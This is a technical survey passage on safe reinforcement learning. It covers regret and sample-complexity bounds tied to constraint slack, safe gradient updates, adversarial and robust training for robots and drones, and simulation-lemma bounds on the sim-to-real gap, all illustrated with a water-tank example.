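### Learning without exceeding the cost limit

A more efficient learner estimates the cost of each action in each state and uses these estimates to bound the cost of policies it has never run. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) analyse such a learner for constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The learner isn't given the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it is given a strictly safe policy, meaning one with slack, and that policy's expected cost.

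Before each episode, the algorithm raises its cost estimates by an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as 1/√n after n visits to a state-action pair. It also raises the estimated rewards of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. Then it picks the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within the limit. The algorithm runs only the baseline until the baseline's raised cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit.

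This rule makes the length of the initial phase very sensitive to slack. Suppose the uncertainty about the baseline's cost is 40/√n after n episodes. With a slack of 4, the uncertainty has to fall to 2, which takes 400 episodes. With a slack of 1, it has to fall to 0.5, which takes 6,400 episodes, or sixteen times as many.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never runs a policy whose expected cost is above the limit d, and its regret over K episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is of order √K/(d − b). The mixing calculation helps explain the factor 1/(d − b). Write s for the slack d − b, and suppose the best policy costs exactly d, but the data only show that it costs at most d + u. When mixed with the baseline, the best policy can run with probability s/(s + u). For u = 1, that is 80% of episodes with a slack of 4 and 50% with a slack of 1. The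 baseline runs in the remaining episodes, a share of about u/s when u is small. Since u shrinks roughly as 1/√k after k episodes, the total loss over K episodes is roughly proportional to √K/s.

If the learner knows the cost of a strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself, Liu and colleagues can bound the total violation by a number that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, K. However, they add up costs across all episodes before measuring the violation, so cautious episodes can cancel out dangerous ones. The bound also grows as the slack shrinks.

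*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) improves the regret bound by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states. Its algorithm is also pessimistic about costs, but it is optimistic about rewards and transition probabilities, so it explores more. It first runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/s², where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps per episode.

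This phase can be long even in a small problem. One of their simulations models a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets. In each ten-step episode, the policy may use a fast, expensive connection for up to five steps on average, and the baseline uses it for one. Without its constants and logarithms, the formula gives a phase of about 550,000 episodes. If the baseline used the connection for four steps, the formula would give almost nine million.

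Neither algorithm broke the constraint in these simulations, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm ran the baseline for far longer. Less conservative baselines led to somewhat lower regret. This seems to contradict the theory, in which less slack means a longer initial phase. A likely explanation is that a less conservative baseline performs better while it runs. The baseline with the most slack is therefore not necessarily the best starting policy.

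### Strict limits need more data even in a simulator

Slack still matters when exploration is harmless. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies a learner that can sample the next state from a simulator for any state and action. Only the final policy has to be safe, and its reward must be within ε of the best safe policy's.

If the final policy may exceed the cost limit by ε, the learner needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, the same order as without any constraint. If the policy must meet the limit exactly, the number rises to about

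SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The Slater constant ζ is the largest slack any policy can achieve, so any baseline's slack is at most ζ. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

With γ = 0.99, the strict requirement takes about 100 times as many samples as the relaxed one when ζ = 10, and about 10,000 times as many when ζ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

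A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy look unsafe and force the learner to choose another. If there is little slack, reducing the cost slightly can mean giving up a lot of reward. To guard against errors, the algorithm tightens the cost limit by ε(1 − γ)ζ/20. For ε = 1, ζ = 10 and γ = 0.99, this is only 0.005 on a scale that goes up to 100, so the cost estimate has to be extremely accurate. A larger tightening would need less data but would give up more reward.

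The same dependence on slack appears in problems that use a long-run average instead of a discounted sum. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound with the factor 1/ζ² for a class of simulator-based algorithms. A candidate policy also needs slack to pass a statistical test before deployment.

### Slack has to survive errors in the model

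The slack in the table above depends on the assumed noise. If the standard deviation is 0.06 instead of 0.05, the slack of the tank baseline with a margin of 0.134 falls from 4 to 2.4. At 0.07 the slack is 0.2, and at 0.08 the baseline itself exceeds the limit.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require a starting policy whose expected cost is below the limit by at least some margin Δ > 0 under every plausible model of the system. The initial model can come from a simulator, as long as the designer can give an error bound that covers the gap between the simulator and the real system.

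The method draws several possible models from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the models become more alike and more policies qualify. The learner must also gather a minimum amount of information in each episode, so it explores only when the highest-reward policy would yield less than that.

Vignola and colleagues' safety proof relies on at least one sampled model being close to the real system. If the bound on the model error is 3 in the norm they use, their formula requires at least 37,000 models for 99% confidence with two state variables, and more than 10^24 with the twelve state variables of a quadrotor. They found that far fewer were enough in practice, and their method also worked on real hardware, but the proof doesn't apply with so few samples.

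### When noise does the exploring

In the linear system x_next = ax + bu + w, where b is now a coefficient instead of a cost, a learner has to estimate a and b. Schiffer and Janson show that safety constraints can help it do so.

If a policy always applies u = −0.5x, a learner can infer from the data only that x_next is about (a − 0.5b)x. This factor is 0.5 when a = 1 and b = 1, but also when a = 1.1 and b = 1.2, so no amount of data from this policy can distinguish the two systems. Learners usually solve this problem by adding random changes to their actions, which worsens performance.

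A safe policy sometimes has to depart from this rule anyway. Suppose a disturbance takes the state to 1, and the policy must apply u = −0.8 to bring it back within its limits. The next state would now be 0.2 under one system and 0.14 under the other, so observing it helps to tell them apart. If the noise regularly pushes the state this far, the corrections needed for safety also provide the exploration.

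The benefit is lower regret over T steps. The first part of their work, from 2024, includes an algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3) for any subgaussian noise, meaning noise with tails at least as thin as those of some normal distribution. The algorithm explores deliberately for about T^(2/3) steps, which leaves an error of about T^(−1/3) in the estimates of a and b. That error adds roughly T^(−1/3) to the regret at each later step, or T^(2/3) in total. Exploring for longer would increase the regret from exploration, while stopping earlier would increase the regret from the remaining error.

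With free exploration, the error after t steps is about 1/√t without a long exploratory phase, and the total loss is of order √T. Over a million steps, that is a loss of 1,000, compared with 10,000 at the slower rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 2024 proof of the √T rate requires the noise to have a constant probability of carrying the state across the whole permitted range. Normal noise meets this condition if the range doesn't grow with T.

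In the 2025 sequel, Schiffer and Janson achieve √T regret for any subgaussian noise, measured against linear rules corrected at the limits. Their argument covers two cases. If the limits are tight enough to affect the best policy, the learner can identify a and b from the corrections. If the limits are loose, the problem is almost unconstrained, and known methods already achieve √T. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because it is the best possible rate even without constraints. Both papers treat only one state variable and one action variable.

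The regret baseline, which is the policy the learner is compared against, needs no slack, but the learner also needs a trusted starting controller. From any state likely to occur, this controller must keep the predicted next state at least b/log T inside its limits, where T is the number of steps. With b = 1, that distance is about 0.14 standard deviations of the noise for 1,000 steps and 0.07 for a million. It is a margin because it is measured in state space, but like slack, it gives the learner room to vary its actions.

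Exploration has no downside only because the constraint applies to the *predicted* next state; noise can still make the actual state violate it. The tank's predicted level must stay below the rim by a margin proportional to the noise, so more noise makes a and b easier to learn but leaves less of the tank usable.

### Limiting each update by the remaining slack

A neural network changes through many small updates to its parameters θ. Let V₀(θ) be the expected reward with its sign reversed, and let V₁(θ) be the expected cost minus the limit, so that the slack is −V₁(θ). Robust safe gradient flow, which Mestres and colleagues use to train their humanoid, finds the direction ξ that solves

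minimise |ξ + ∇V₀(θ)|² subject to αV₁(θ) + ∇V₁(θ)·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0,

and then sets θ_next = θ + hξ, where h is the step size. The constants α and β are positive, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction of fastest increase.

Without the constraint, ξ would be −∇V₀, the direction that improves the reward fastest. The term ∇V₁·ξ is the predicted rate at which the cost rises along ξ, and the constraint caps this rate in proportion to the slack. At zero slack, the predicted cost can't rise at all. The last term accounts for curvature, which makes the prediction less accurate for larger changes.

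If ∇V₁ changes at a rate of at most L and h is no larger than either 1/α or β/L, each update keeps at least a fraction 1 − αh of the slack. With αh = 0.1, for example, a slack of 4 is still at least 3.6 after one update. This is the control barrier condition applied to successive policies instead of successive states. Methods that subtract λ times the cost from the reward lack this protection and can exceed the limit while λ is still too small.

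The guarantee assumes exact values and gradients, but a learner must estimate them from trial runs. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many episodes an earlier version of the method needs for each update. If the change in parameters is small, the number grows as 1/s², where s is the estimated slack. For the tank's 100-step episodes with αh = 0.1, estimating the cost well enough for 98% confidence takes about 7,000 episodes at a slack of 4 and 114,000 at a slack of 1. Estimating the gradient can take many more.

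In the humanoid study, Mestres and colleagues also allow for systematic errors, or biases, in the estimates. If the starting policy has slack s and the step size is constant, then with high probability

V₁(θ_t) ≤ −(1 − αh)^t s + (1 − (1 − αh)^t)c

after t updates. The constant c is

c = e₁ + ε + (√n·e₂ + ε)²/(2α(β − Lh)),

where e₁ bounds the bias in the estimated cost, e₂ the bias in each component of its gradient, ε the sampling error, and n is the number of parameters.

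A safe starting policy therefore keeps any violation below c, and its slack delays any violation. With s = 4, c = 1 and αh = 0.01, the formula guarantees that the expected cost stays within the limit for the first 160 updates. Mestres and colleagues suggest tightening the limit by c to extend the guarantee to all of training. The starting policy must then meet the tightened limit, so it needs a slack of at least c.

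In a large network, even a small bias in the gradient can use up the baseline's slack. With α = β = 1 and small steps, a bias of 0.01 in each gradient component adds about 5 to c if the network has 100,000 parameters. This alone exceeds the slack of 4 in the tank example, and collecting more runs doesn't reduce the bias. More runs do reduce the sampling error, but it takes many of them. If each gradient component is at most 1 in size, the formula requires almost 500 million runs per update to guarantee ε = 0.1 throughout 1,000 updates with 99% confidence.

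### Trials on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the real robots without further training. While walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 m high, stay within limits on roll and pitch, and keep its centre of pressure within the support area of its feet. It also learned to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 m, and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m.

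In simulation, the walking policy violated its constraints in far fewer episodes than one trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm without a safety constraint, and earned a comparable reward by the end of training. The squatting policy had fewer violations than policies trained with two established constrained methods. Standard PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which differed from task to task, so the main practical advantage of the method here may be that it is easier to tune.

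The drone had to avoid obstacles, some of which moved towards it, while reaching a target that changed every five seconds. The violation rate stayed low throughout simulated training, and the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

These results don't confirm the theoretical guarantee, because the implementation did not meet several of its assumptions. Mestres and colleagues used fewer runs per update than the theory requires and did not satisfy its condition on the step size. They used learned value functions and other common shortcuts to make their estimates, and have no tight bounds on the resulting biases. The policies sampled actions from a normal distribution, which breaks an assumption that certain quantities are bounded, although cutting off extreme actions and observations would fix this. For crawling, they lowered the height limit from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during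 training, but the proof assumes a fixed constraint.

The robots' behaviour was safer than the loose theoretical bounds suggested. But all the learning took place in simulation, so the trials did not test whether a real robot could learn by this method without violating its constraints.

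## Can training against disturbances make a policy robustly safe?

When a policy learns entirely in a simulator, safety violations do no harm, so designers can deliberately disturb it during training. A policy trained against strong disturbances may learn to keep a sufficient safety margin without anyone calculating it.

In adversarial training, a second learner, the adversary, chooses the disturbance within limits set by the designer. Each round goes as follows:

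1. The policy and the adversary act together in the simulator.
2. The adversary changes its rule to raise the policy's safety cost or lower its reward.
3. The policy changes its rule to earn more reward within the cost limit against this adversary.

Suppose the adversary can push the tank's level by up to 0.1 per step, and the policy has ρ = 0.5 and can adjust only its set-point r, which starts at 1. The adversary learns to push steadily upward, because that causes the most overflow, and the policy responds by lowering r. If no overflow is allowed, training should settle at r = 0.8, which leaves the same margin of 0.2 that the worst-case formula gives. The method also works on machines for which no such formula exists, but the margin can be too small if the adversary fails to find the worst disturbances.

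### The worst model for reward and the worst model for cost

A robust Markov decision process turns this contest into an optimisation problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes its uncertainty set as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with past data. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case return over this set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) adds safety constraints, each with its own worst case. For a single cost limit, the problem is

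maximise min over P of E_P[sum of rewards] subject to max over P of E_P[sum of costs] ≤ d,

where P ranges over the models in the set.

In the tank, a downward push reduces reward the most and an upward push causes the most overflow, so it matters whether the adversary targets reward and overflow separately. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) combines the task cost and the constraint costs into one weighted sum. Suppose the reward at each step is the tank's level, minus a penalty λ if the level is above the limit. With r = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, a steady downward push leaves the level at 0.7, while a push just strong enough to overfill the tank leaves it at about 1. Overfilling therefore reduces the penalized reward more only if λ is above 0.3. With a smaller λ, the adversary always drains the tank, so no violations occur and a learner that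 raises λ only after violations never raises it.

Separate worst cases also mean that methods for the robust problem can't assume strong duality, the property that lets a learner solve the constrained problem by finding the right λ. With a single model, strong duality holds partly because a single policy can replace a random mixture of two, as in the argument of Fan and colleagues. But that policy depends on how often the system visits each state, which differs between models, so a replacement that works in one model generally fails in another.

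Most of these methods let the adversary choose the model separately for every state and action. The worst case then follows from a calculation one step at a time:

Q(x, u) = c(x, u) + γ max over P of E_P[V(x_next)],

where V(x) is the worst-case future cost from state x. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that, for a fixed policy, some worst-case model depends only on the current state and action, so the adversary needs no memory. However, this freedom can make the set larger than the designer intended. If the true tank follows x_next = ax + u for one unknown a between 0.98 and 1.02, the adversary may still use 1.02 when the tank is full and 0.98 when it is low. The resulting policy is safe for every constant a in the range, but may be more conservative than necessary.

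### Perturbing recorded transitions

An adversary that interferes with a real machine during training could damage it. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) avoid this by disturbing the data instead of the machine. The policy runs in an undisturbed environment, and the algorithm stores each state, action and next state. One neural network then shifts the stored next states to lower the estimated future reward, and another shifts them to raise the estimated future cost. The algorithm uses the shifted states to update its reward and cost estimates, then uses those estimates to improve the policy.

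The uncertainty set contains every model within a given optimal transport cost of the nominal model. Optimal transport cost generalises the Wasserstein distance by letting the designer choose the cost assigned to moving a state. Queeney and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, finding the worst model in such a set is equivalent to finding the worst shift of each next state.

The training is aimed at "general environment disturbances", but the protection it gives depends on how shifts in the state are penalized. In the experiments, each shift is a percentage of the state's most recent change, about 2% on average. When the tank rests at its set-point, the level doesn't change, so the shift is zero. A tank resting at r = 1 would therefore pass this training, even though the smallest upward push would overfill it. The theory also allows a penalty based on absolute distance, which would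 cover such pushes.

Queeney and colleagues trained five policies per method on each of five simulated tasks, which involved a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They then tested the policies in environments with altered dynamics. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and a policy counted as safe if it violated its constraint in at most 100 of them. The table gives reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

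| Training method | Safe test cases | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary controls 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Adversary controls 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Risk-averse average over models | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
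| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, had access to half of the test environments and earned the most reward. When it varied a different parameter from the one changed in the tests, it was barely safer than standard training. The stronger adversary was about as safe as the perturbation method, but it reduced reward and caused violations during training. Even the best two methods failed in about one case in eight, even though a policy could have violations in a tenth of all steps and still count as safe.

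### Learning a robust invariant set

For a hard constraint, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, instead learn the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. As before, l(x) is the distance to the edge of the safe set, negative outside it. The algorithm, called policy iteration, alternates two steps. It first evaluates the current policy π by solving

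V(x) = (1 − γ)l(x) + γ min{ l(x), min over w of V(f(x, π(x), w)) }.

It then improves the policy by choosing, in each state x, the action u that maximises the worst-case next value, min over w of V(f(x, u, w)).

Suppose the tank starts with r = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, and pushes can be as large as 0.1. Steady pushes of that size raise the level towards 1.1 from any lower start, so V is negative everywhere for γ close to 1. V is slightly less negative at low levels, where overflow takes longer, so the improved policy drains the tank at full power. If the pump can drain 0.1 per step, the level never rises above its starting point under this policy, and V(x) = l(x). One round therefore finds the largest robust invariant set, which is every level up to 1.

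Li and colleagues prove that the value never falls in any state from one round to the next and that it converges to the value of the safest policy. It never falls because the new policy does at least as well as the old one over one step, and repeating the comparison at each later step extends this to the whole future. The states where the final value is at least zero form the largest robust invariant set as γ approaches 1.

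With a smaller γ, the algorithm errs by labeling unsafe states as safe. If the pump can drain only 0.08 per step, the level rises by 0.02 per step under the worst pushes, and no state is safe forever. The equation gives V(x) = 1 − x − 0.02γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, this is positive for every level below 0.62, so the algorithm would label those levels safe. With γ = 0.99, it would correctly label no level safe.

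The safest policy empties the tank, which makes it useless. Li and colleagues therefore train a second policy to maximise reward while choosing only actions whose safety value is at least zero.

The convergence proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions. For continuous systems, neural networks approximate the value, both policies and the adversary, and nobody has bounded the resulting errors. The adversary improves by small gradient steps, so it can miss a more harmful disturbance that differs greatly from its current one. The reward-seeking policy is also trained with a single penalty weight on the safety value averaged over stored states. High values in many safe states can offset negative values in a few dangerous ones, a problem similar to that of using an expected cost.

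The networks learned safety boundaries that closely matched the true ones in a test system with known boundaries. The system was a mass with position and velocity between −2 and 2, which could accelerate by up to 1 in either direction against disturbances of up to 0.5. The worst disturbance leaves only 0.5 of braking, so the highest safe speed at a distance of 1 from the position limit is about 1.0, compared with 1.4 without disturbances.

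Li and colleagues then trained a cart-pole to keep its pole within 0.2 radians of upright and a two-dimensional quadrotor to keep its height between 0.5 and 1.5. The disturbances could be half as large as the control inputs. Their policies had no violations against the learned adversary over five training seeds. Two comparison methods, one with an expected-cost limit and one using reachability without disturbances, violated the constraints substantially. With no disturbance, the new method also had no violations and earned similar returns. The new method violated the constraints considerably during training, so Li and colleagues restrict learning to simulators.

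### Keeping many safe actions available

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) report in *Viability of Future Actions* that some robustness can arise without an adversary. They study entropy regularisation, which many algorithms already use to encourage exploration. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. The learner maximises reward plus α times the entropy, where α is the temperature.

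In a state with k safe actions, a safe policy's entropy is at most ln k, so the maximum is lower near a constraint, where fewer actions are safe. Suppose the tank's policy can change the level by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2, with no disturbance. All five actions are safe at a level of 0.8, but only three are safe at 1, so the maximum entropy is lower at 1 by ln 5 − ln 3, or about 0.51. Roughly, this difference outweighs 0.2 of lost reward if the temperature α is above 0.4, so a high temperature favours lower levels.

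The learned policy gives every action, including unsafe ones, some probability. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for failure makes the probability of unsafe actions as small as desired. Once the penalty exceeds some finite value, the policy's most likely action is always safe in the undisturbed system, so the designer can deploy a policy that takes only that action. A higher temperature requires a higher penalty, because otherwise the entropy bonus outweighs the penalty.

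A pendulum and a hopping robot were trained without noise, then tested with uniform random noise added to their actions, for 100 episodes at each training temperature. The pendulum earned more reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it, and failed beyond 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and tolerated stronger noise. Higher temperatures also made the hopper more robust, but it moved more slowly, and under some policies it stood still.

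The theory doesn't establish how much noise a policy can withstand at a given temperature. The number of safe actions is also a poor measure of the margin against disturbances that don't resemble actions, such as a gauge that always reads low. Changing the temperature adjusts how conservative the policy is, but Massiani and colleagues leave a proof of robustness to future work, so the resulting margin still has to be measured.

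### Training a guide with disturbed actions

In *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2024) compared entropy with random and adversarial changes to actions. They trained a policy, the guide, to move a simulated robot around hazards without a particular goal. A second policy, the student, then learned to reach a goal in an environment with a different mass and friction. The guide took over whenever the robot incurred a safety cost, so it acted later than a safety filter would.

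They first tested the guides on the original tasks under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its training value. The table shows the highest expected cost for guides trained with random action noise.

| Weight of noise in training | Task 1 (limit 5) | Task 2 (limit 8) | Task 3 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.06 | 843 | 353 | 635 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
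| 0.17 | 781 | 693 | 725 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

Noise made a very large difference in some cases, but more noise was not consistently better. Only two guides stayed within the limit in the worst case, both in the easiest task. No guide trained with adversarial actions or extra entropy did so in any task. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained too few guides to draw conclusions about the best noise level.

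A guide that is safe on its own can still make a student's early training less safe. In the first task, the guide with weight 0.29 had a worst-case cost of only 3.2. Yet for students that chose actions at random, using it raised the first epoch's cost by 195% in the worst case compared with learning alone, although it lowered the cost by 19% on average over the 64 combinations. In a more successful trial in the second task, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, a student with a noise-trained guide was almost completely safe from the start.

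Under their theorem, a guide remains safe after transfer if it is safe for every model within some distance δ of the training model. But δ has to be large enough to cover the new environment, which is unknown during training. Training with action noise also doesn't prove that the guide is safe throughout that range.

### Defending against false observations

Liu and colleagues propose protecting policies that have no slack against observation errors by training them while an attacker corrupts their observations. They use two kinds of attacker. The first maximises cost, and a policy that meets its cost limit against the most damaging attacker within a given error bound also meets it against every weaker one. The second maximises reward, so training against it keeps the policy away from rewarding but unsafe behaviour.

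Random sensor noise is a weak substitute for these attackers. A constant gauge error of V shifts the tank's level by V. If the error is instead drawn independently at each step, uniformly between −V and V, the level's deviation has a standard deviation of only V/3 at ρ = 0.5, so training with random errors would seldom expose the policy to a deviation close to V. The guarantee in the attacker's case also requires the true maximum-cost attacker, and a neural network may find a weaker one.

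### Responding to the wind during flight

A policy that prepares for the worst disturbance everywhere performs worse than it needs to if it can estimate the disturbance it faces. *BRACE* presents a drone policy that estimates the wind from errors in a model's predictions and adjusts its route. Training starts without wind, then adds randomly generated wind fields with forces between 0.1 and 0.5 times the drone's weight.

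In new wind fields of the same kind, the simulated drone reached its goal without a collision in 59% of runs on one map and 66% on another, compared with 45% and 51% for the same type of policy without a wind estimate. With forces between 0.2 and 0.4 times the drone's weight, success rose to 81% and almost 100%. On a real drone flying among virtual obstacles in wind from blowers, the full policy succeeded in 16 of 20 flights with opposing winds and 13 of 20 with wind from one side. Without the wind estimate, the policy succeeded in 11 of 20 and 5 of 20. Only the difference with wind from one side was statistically significant.

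Training can't increase a drone's thrust, which may explain some of the failures. Above a disturbance strength derived in the study, there is at least one state where no action satisfies the drone's control barrier condition. In the study's example, a drift of 2.75 exceeds the vehicle's maximum speed of 2. A better tracking controller can't solve this problem, but a planner can sometimes avoid the places where the vehicle lacks control.

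### What zero violations prove

If an adversary finds a violation, the policy is unsafe in that model, but failing to find one doesn't prove the policy safe, because the adversary may be too weak. Suppose the tank's policy has r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, and pushes can reach 0.1. An untrained adversary that pushes at random produces a typical deviation of 0.13, so the tank usually runs for 1,000 steps without a violation. But seven consecutive upward pushes of 0.1 cause a violation by raising the level from 0.5 to 1.02.

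Li and colleagues tested their policy against the same adversary it trained with, so the result is ambiguous. The policy may have learned to beat that adversary without becoming safe against others. A harder test would freeze the policy and train several new adversaries against it, starting from different states. This could expose hidden failures, but even a result with no failures would apply only to the disturbances those adversaries tried.

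A zero score against one kind of disturbance gives little reason to expect safety against another. In *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a cart-pole policy trained against adversarial forces handled random input noise well but was less robust to a change in the pole's length. Conventional controllers with an approximate model were more robust to the changed length than the reinforcement-learning policies were.

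### Using the trained policy with a separate check

Training can supply a good candidate policy and a candidate for the robust invariant set, even if it doesn't supply the proof. A designer can check that the set meets the definition without knowing how training found it.

This check catches the error caused by a small discount factor. With a pump that drains 0.08 per step, the algorithm with γ = 0.95 labels every level below 0.62 as safe. At 0.61, the worst push raises the level to 0.63 even with the pump at full power, so the set fails the check. With a pump that drains 0.1 per step, a network that places the boundary at 0.97 instead of 1 gives a set that passes, and the operator loses the use of only 0.03 of the tank.

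Where checking every state is impractical, as for a quadrotor, the designer can put the trained policy behind a predictive safety filter. Robust training then makes the filter intervene less often. If the training adversary is too weak, performance suffers but the system stays safe, as long as the filter's baseline works on the real machine and the disturbances there stay within the filter's assumed bound.

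## How much of a guarantee obtained in simulation survives deployment?

When a policy meets its cost limit in a simulator, that result holds only for the simulator's dynamics. The difference between these and the real system's dynamics is called the simulation gap. Even a gap that is tiny at every step can matter over a long run, because an early error changes all the states that follow.

### How a small gap accumulates

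Suppose the same policy runs in the simulator and on the real system from the same starting state. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two systems' next-state distributions, over all states and actions. We can then match the systems' random draws so that, while they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε.

The probability that the two systems have separated by step t is therefore at most tε. Before they separate, they incur the same costs. Afterwards, their costs differ by at most 1 per step if 1 is the maximum cost. The difference in expected discounted cost is at most the sum of γ^t · tε over all steps, which is

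γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 9.9. A policy's total cost cannot exceed 100, so a gap of 0.001 per step can change the total by almost a tenth of that limit.

Researchers call a result of this kind a simulation lemma. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits the classic version to Kearns and Singh and proves another with twice the constant above. This version uses the average gap over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator instead of the largest gap, so simulator errors in states the policy rarely visits have little effect on the bound.

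The effect of the gap depends heavily on how far ahead the cost counts. For ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.9% of the scale at γ = 0.9, 9.9% at γ = 0.99 and 99.9% at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps T. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) gives εT² for errors in the transition probabilities, and the matching argument gives about half of that. In the tank's 100-step episodes, ε = 0.001 allows about 5 extra violations, which is the entire limit.

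The chance of at least one violation grows more slowly. It can't change by more than the probability that the two systems separate, which is at most Tε, or 10% for the same 100 steps. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the lemma in two corresponding forms, one using the distance between the distributions of whole runs and the other adding up the errors from each step.

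### When the bound becomes vacuous

At γ = 0.99, the formula reaches 100 when ε is about 0.01, and from there on it excludes nothing. The exact bound on the probability of separation, 1 − (1 − ε)^t, gives a sharper result:

γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

This bound is 9.0 for ε = 0.001 and about 50 for ε = 0.01, and it cannot be tightened without further information. Suppose the simulated tank never cracks, but the real one cracks with probability 0.001 at each step and then costs 1 per step forever. The expected cost is 0 in the simulator and exactly 9.0 in reality. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the analysis in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) to argue that improvement must come from how the simulator is trained.

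For an operator, the bound stops being useful much earlier, when it exceeds the cost limit. To keep the real cost within d, the operator has to train with the stricter limit d − γε/(1 − γ)². If d = 10 and ε = 0.001, the simulated cost has to stay below 0.1. If d = 5 with the same ε, the simulated limit is negative, so no policy can qualify until ε is below about 0.0005.

Few simulators of physical systems are that accurate. If the noise on the tank is normal with standard deviation 0.05, the simulator must predict the average next level to within 0.000125 to keep the total variation gap to 0.001. If the true tank follows x_next = 1.02x + u + w and the simulator omits the 0.02x term, its prediction at a level of 0.75 is off by 0.015, which gives a total variation distance of about 0.12. With that gap at every step, even the sharper formula allows 92 units of extra cost.

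The true effect is far smaller than the bound. For a policy with r = 0.75 and ρ = 0.5, the missing term raises the average level by about 0.03. If each step above the limit has a cost of 1, the expected discounted cost rises from about 0.001 to 0.009. The bound is roughly 10,000 times larger than this increase.

Total variation distance causes much of this looseness because it measures how often two predictions differ but not by how much. Without noise, the distance between two different predictions is 1, however small the difference.

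### Training on a simplified model

A guarantee can be tighter if the designer knows where the gap comes from. In the quadrotor problem of Rabiei and colleagues, it arises because the simplified model ignores the lag between the commanded and actual tilt. On the full drone, a tracking controller turns the drone towards the commanded tilt. Their theorem states that the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

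1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the limit on the expected number of violations in the simplified model, which also bounds the probability of a violation there.
- e₀ is the expected tracking error at the start, meaning the distance between the actual and commanded tilt.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the tracking error left after one step if the command stays the same.
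- β is the tracking error added per unit of change in the command.
- D is an upper limit on the total expected change in the command over the run.
- L is the most that the next-state distribution can change, in total variation, per unit of tracking error.

The proof follows the accumulation argument. At step t, a tracking error of e_t creates a gap of at most Le_t between the simplified and full systems. The probability that they separate during the run is at most the sum of these gaps. Each error shrinks by a factor of α per step, so an error of size e contributes at most e(1 + α + α² + …), or e/(1 − α), to the sum of errors. The initial error is e₀, and changes in the command add at most βD in total, so the errors sum to at most (e₀ + βD)/(1 − α). Multiplying this by L gives the last term of the theorem. The simplified system violates the constraint with probability at most δ, so the full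 system violates it with probability at most δ plus the probability of separation.

In the first step of their proof, Rabiei and colleagues use the largest gap over all states and commands, which an average tracking error does not bound. The conclusion still follows if the proof uses the average gap along the real run instead.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula because D covers the whole run. If the policy keeps changing its command, D grows with the length of the run. D also has to hold on the full system, where poor tracking can cause the policy to issue more corrections.

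Suppose δ = 0.01, L = 0.1 per radian, e₀ = 0.05 radians, β = 0.5 and D = 0.3 radians, so that e₀ + βD = 0.2. If the tracking controller halves its error at each step (α = 0.5), the theorem guarantees safety with probability 95%. If it removes only a tenth of the error (α = 0.9), the guarantee falls to 79%.

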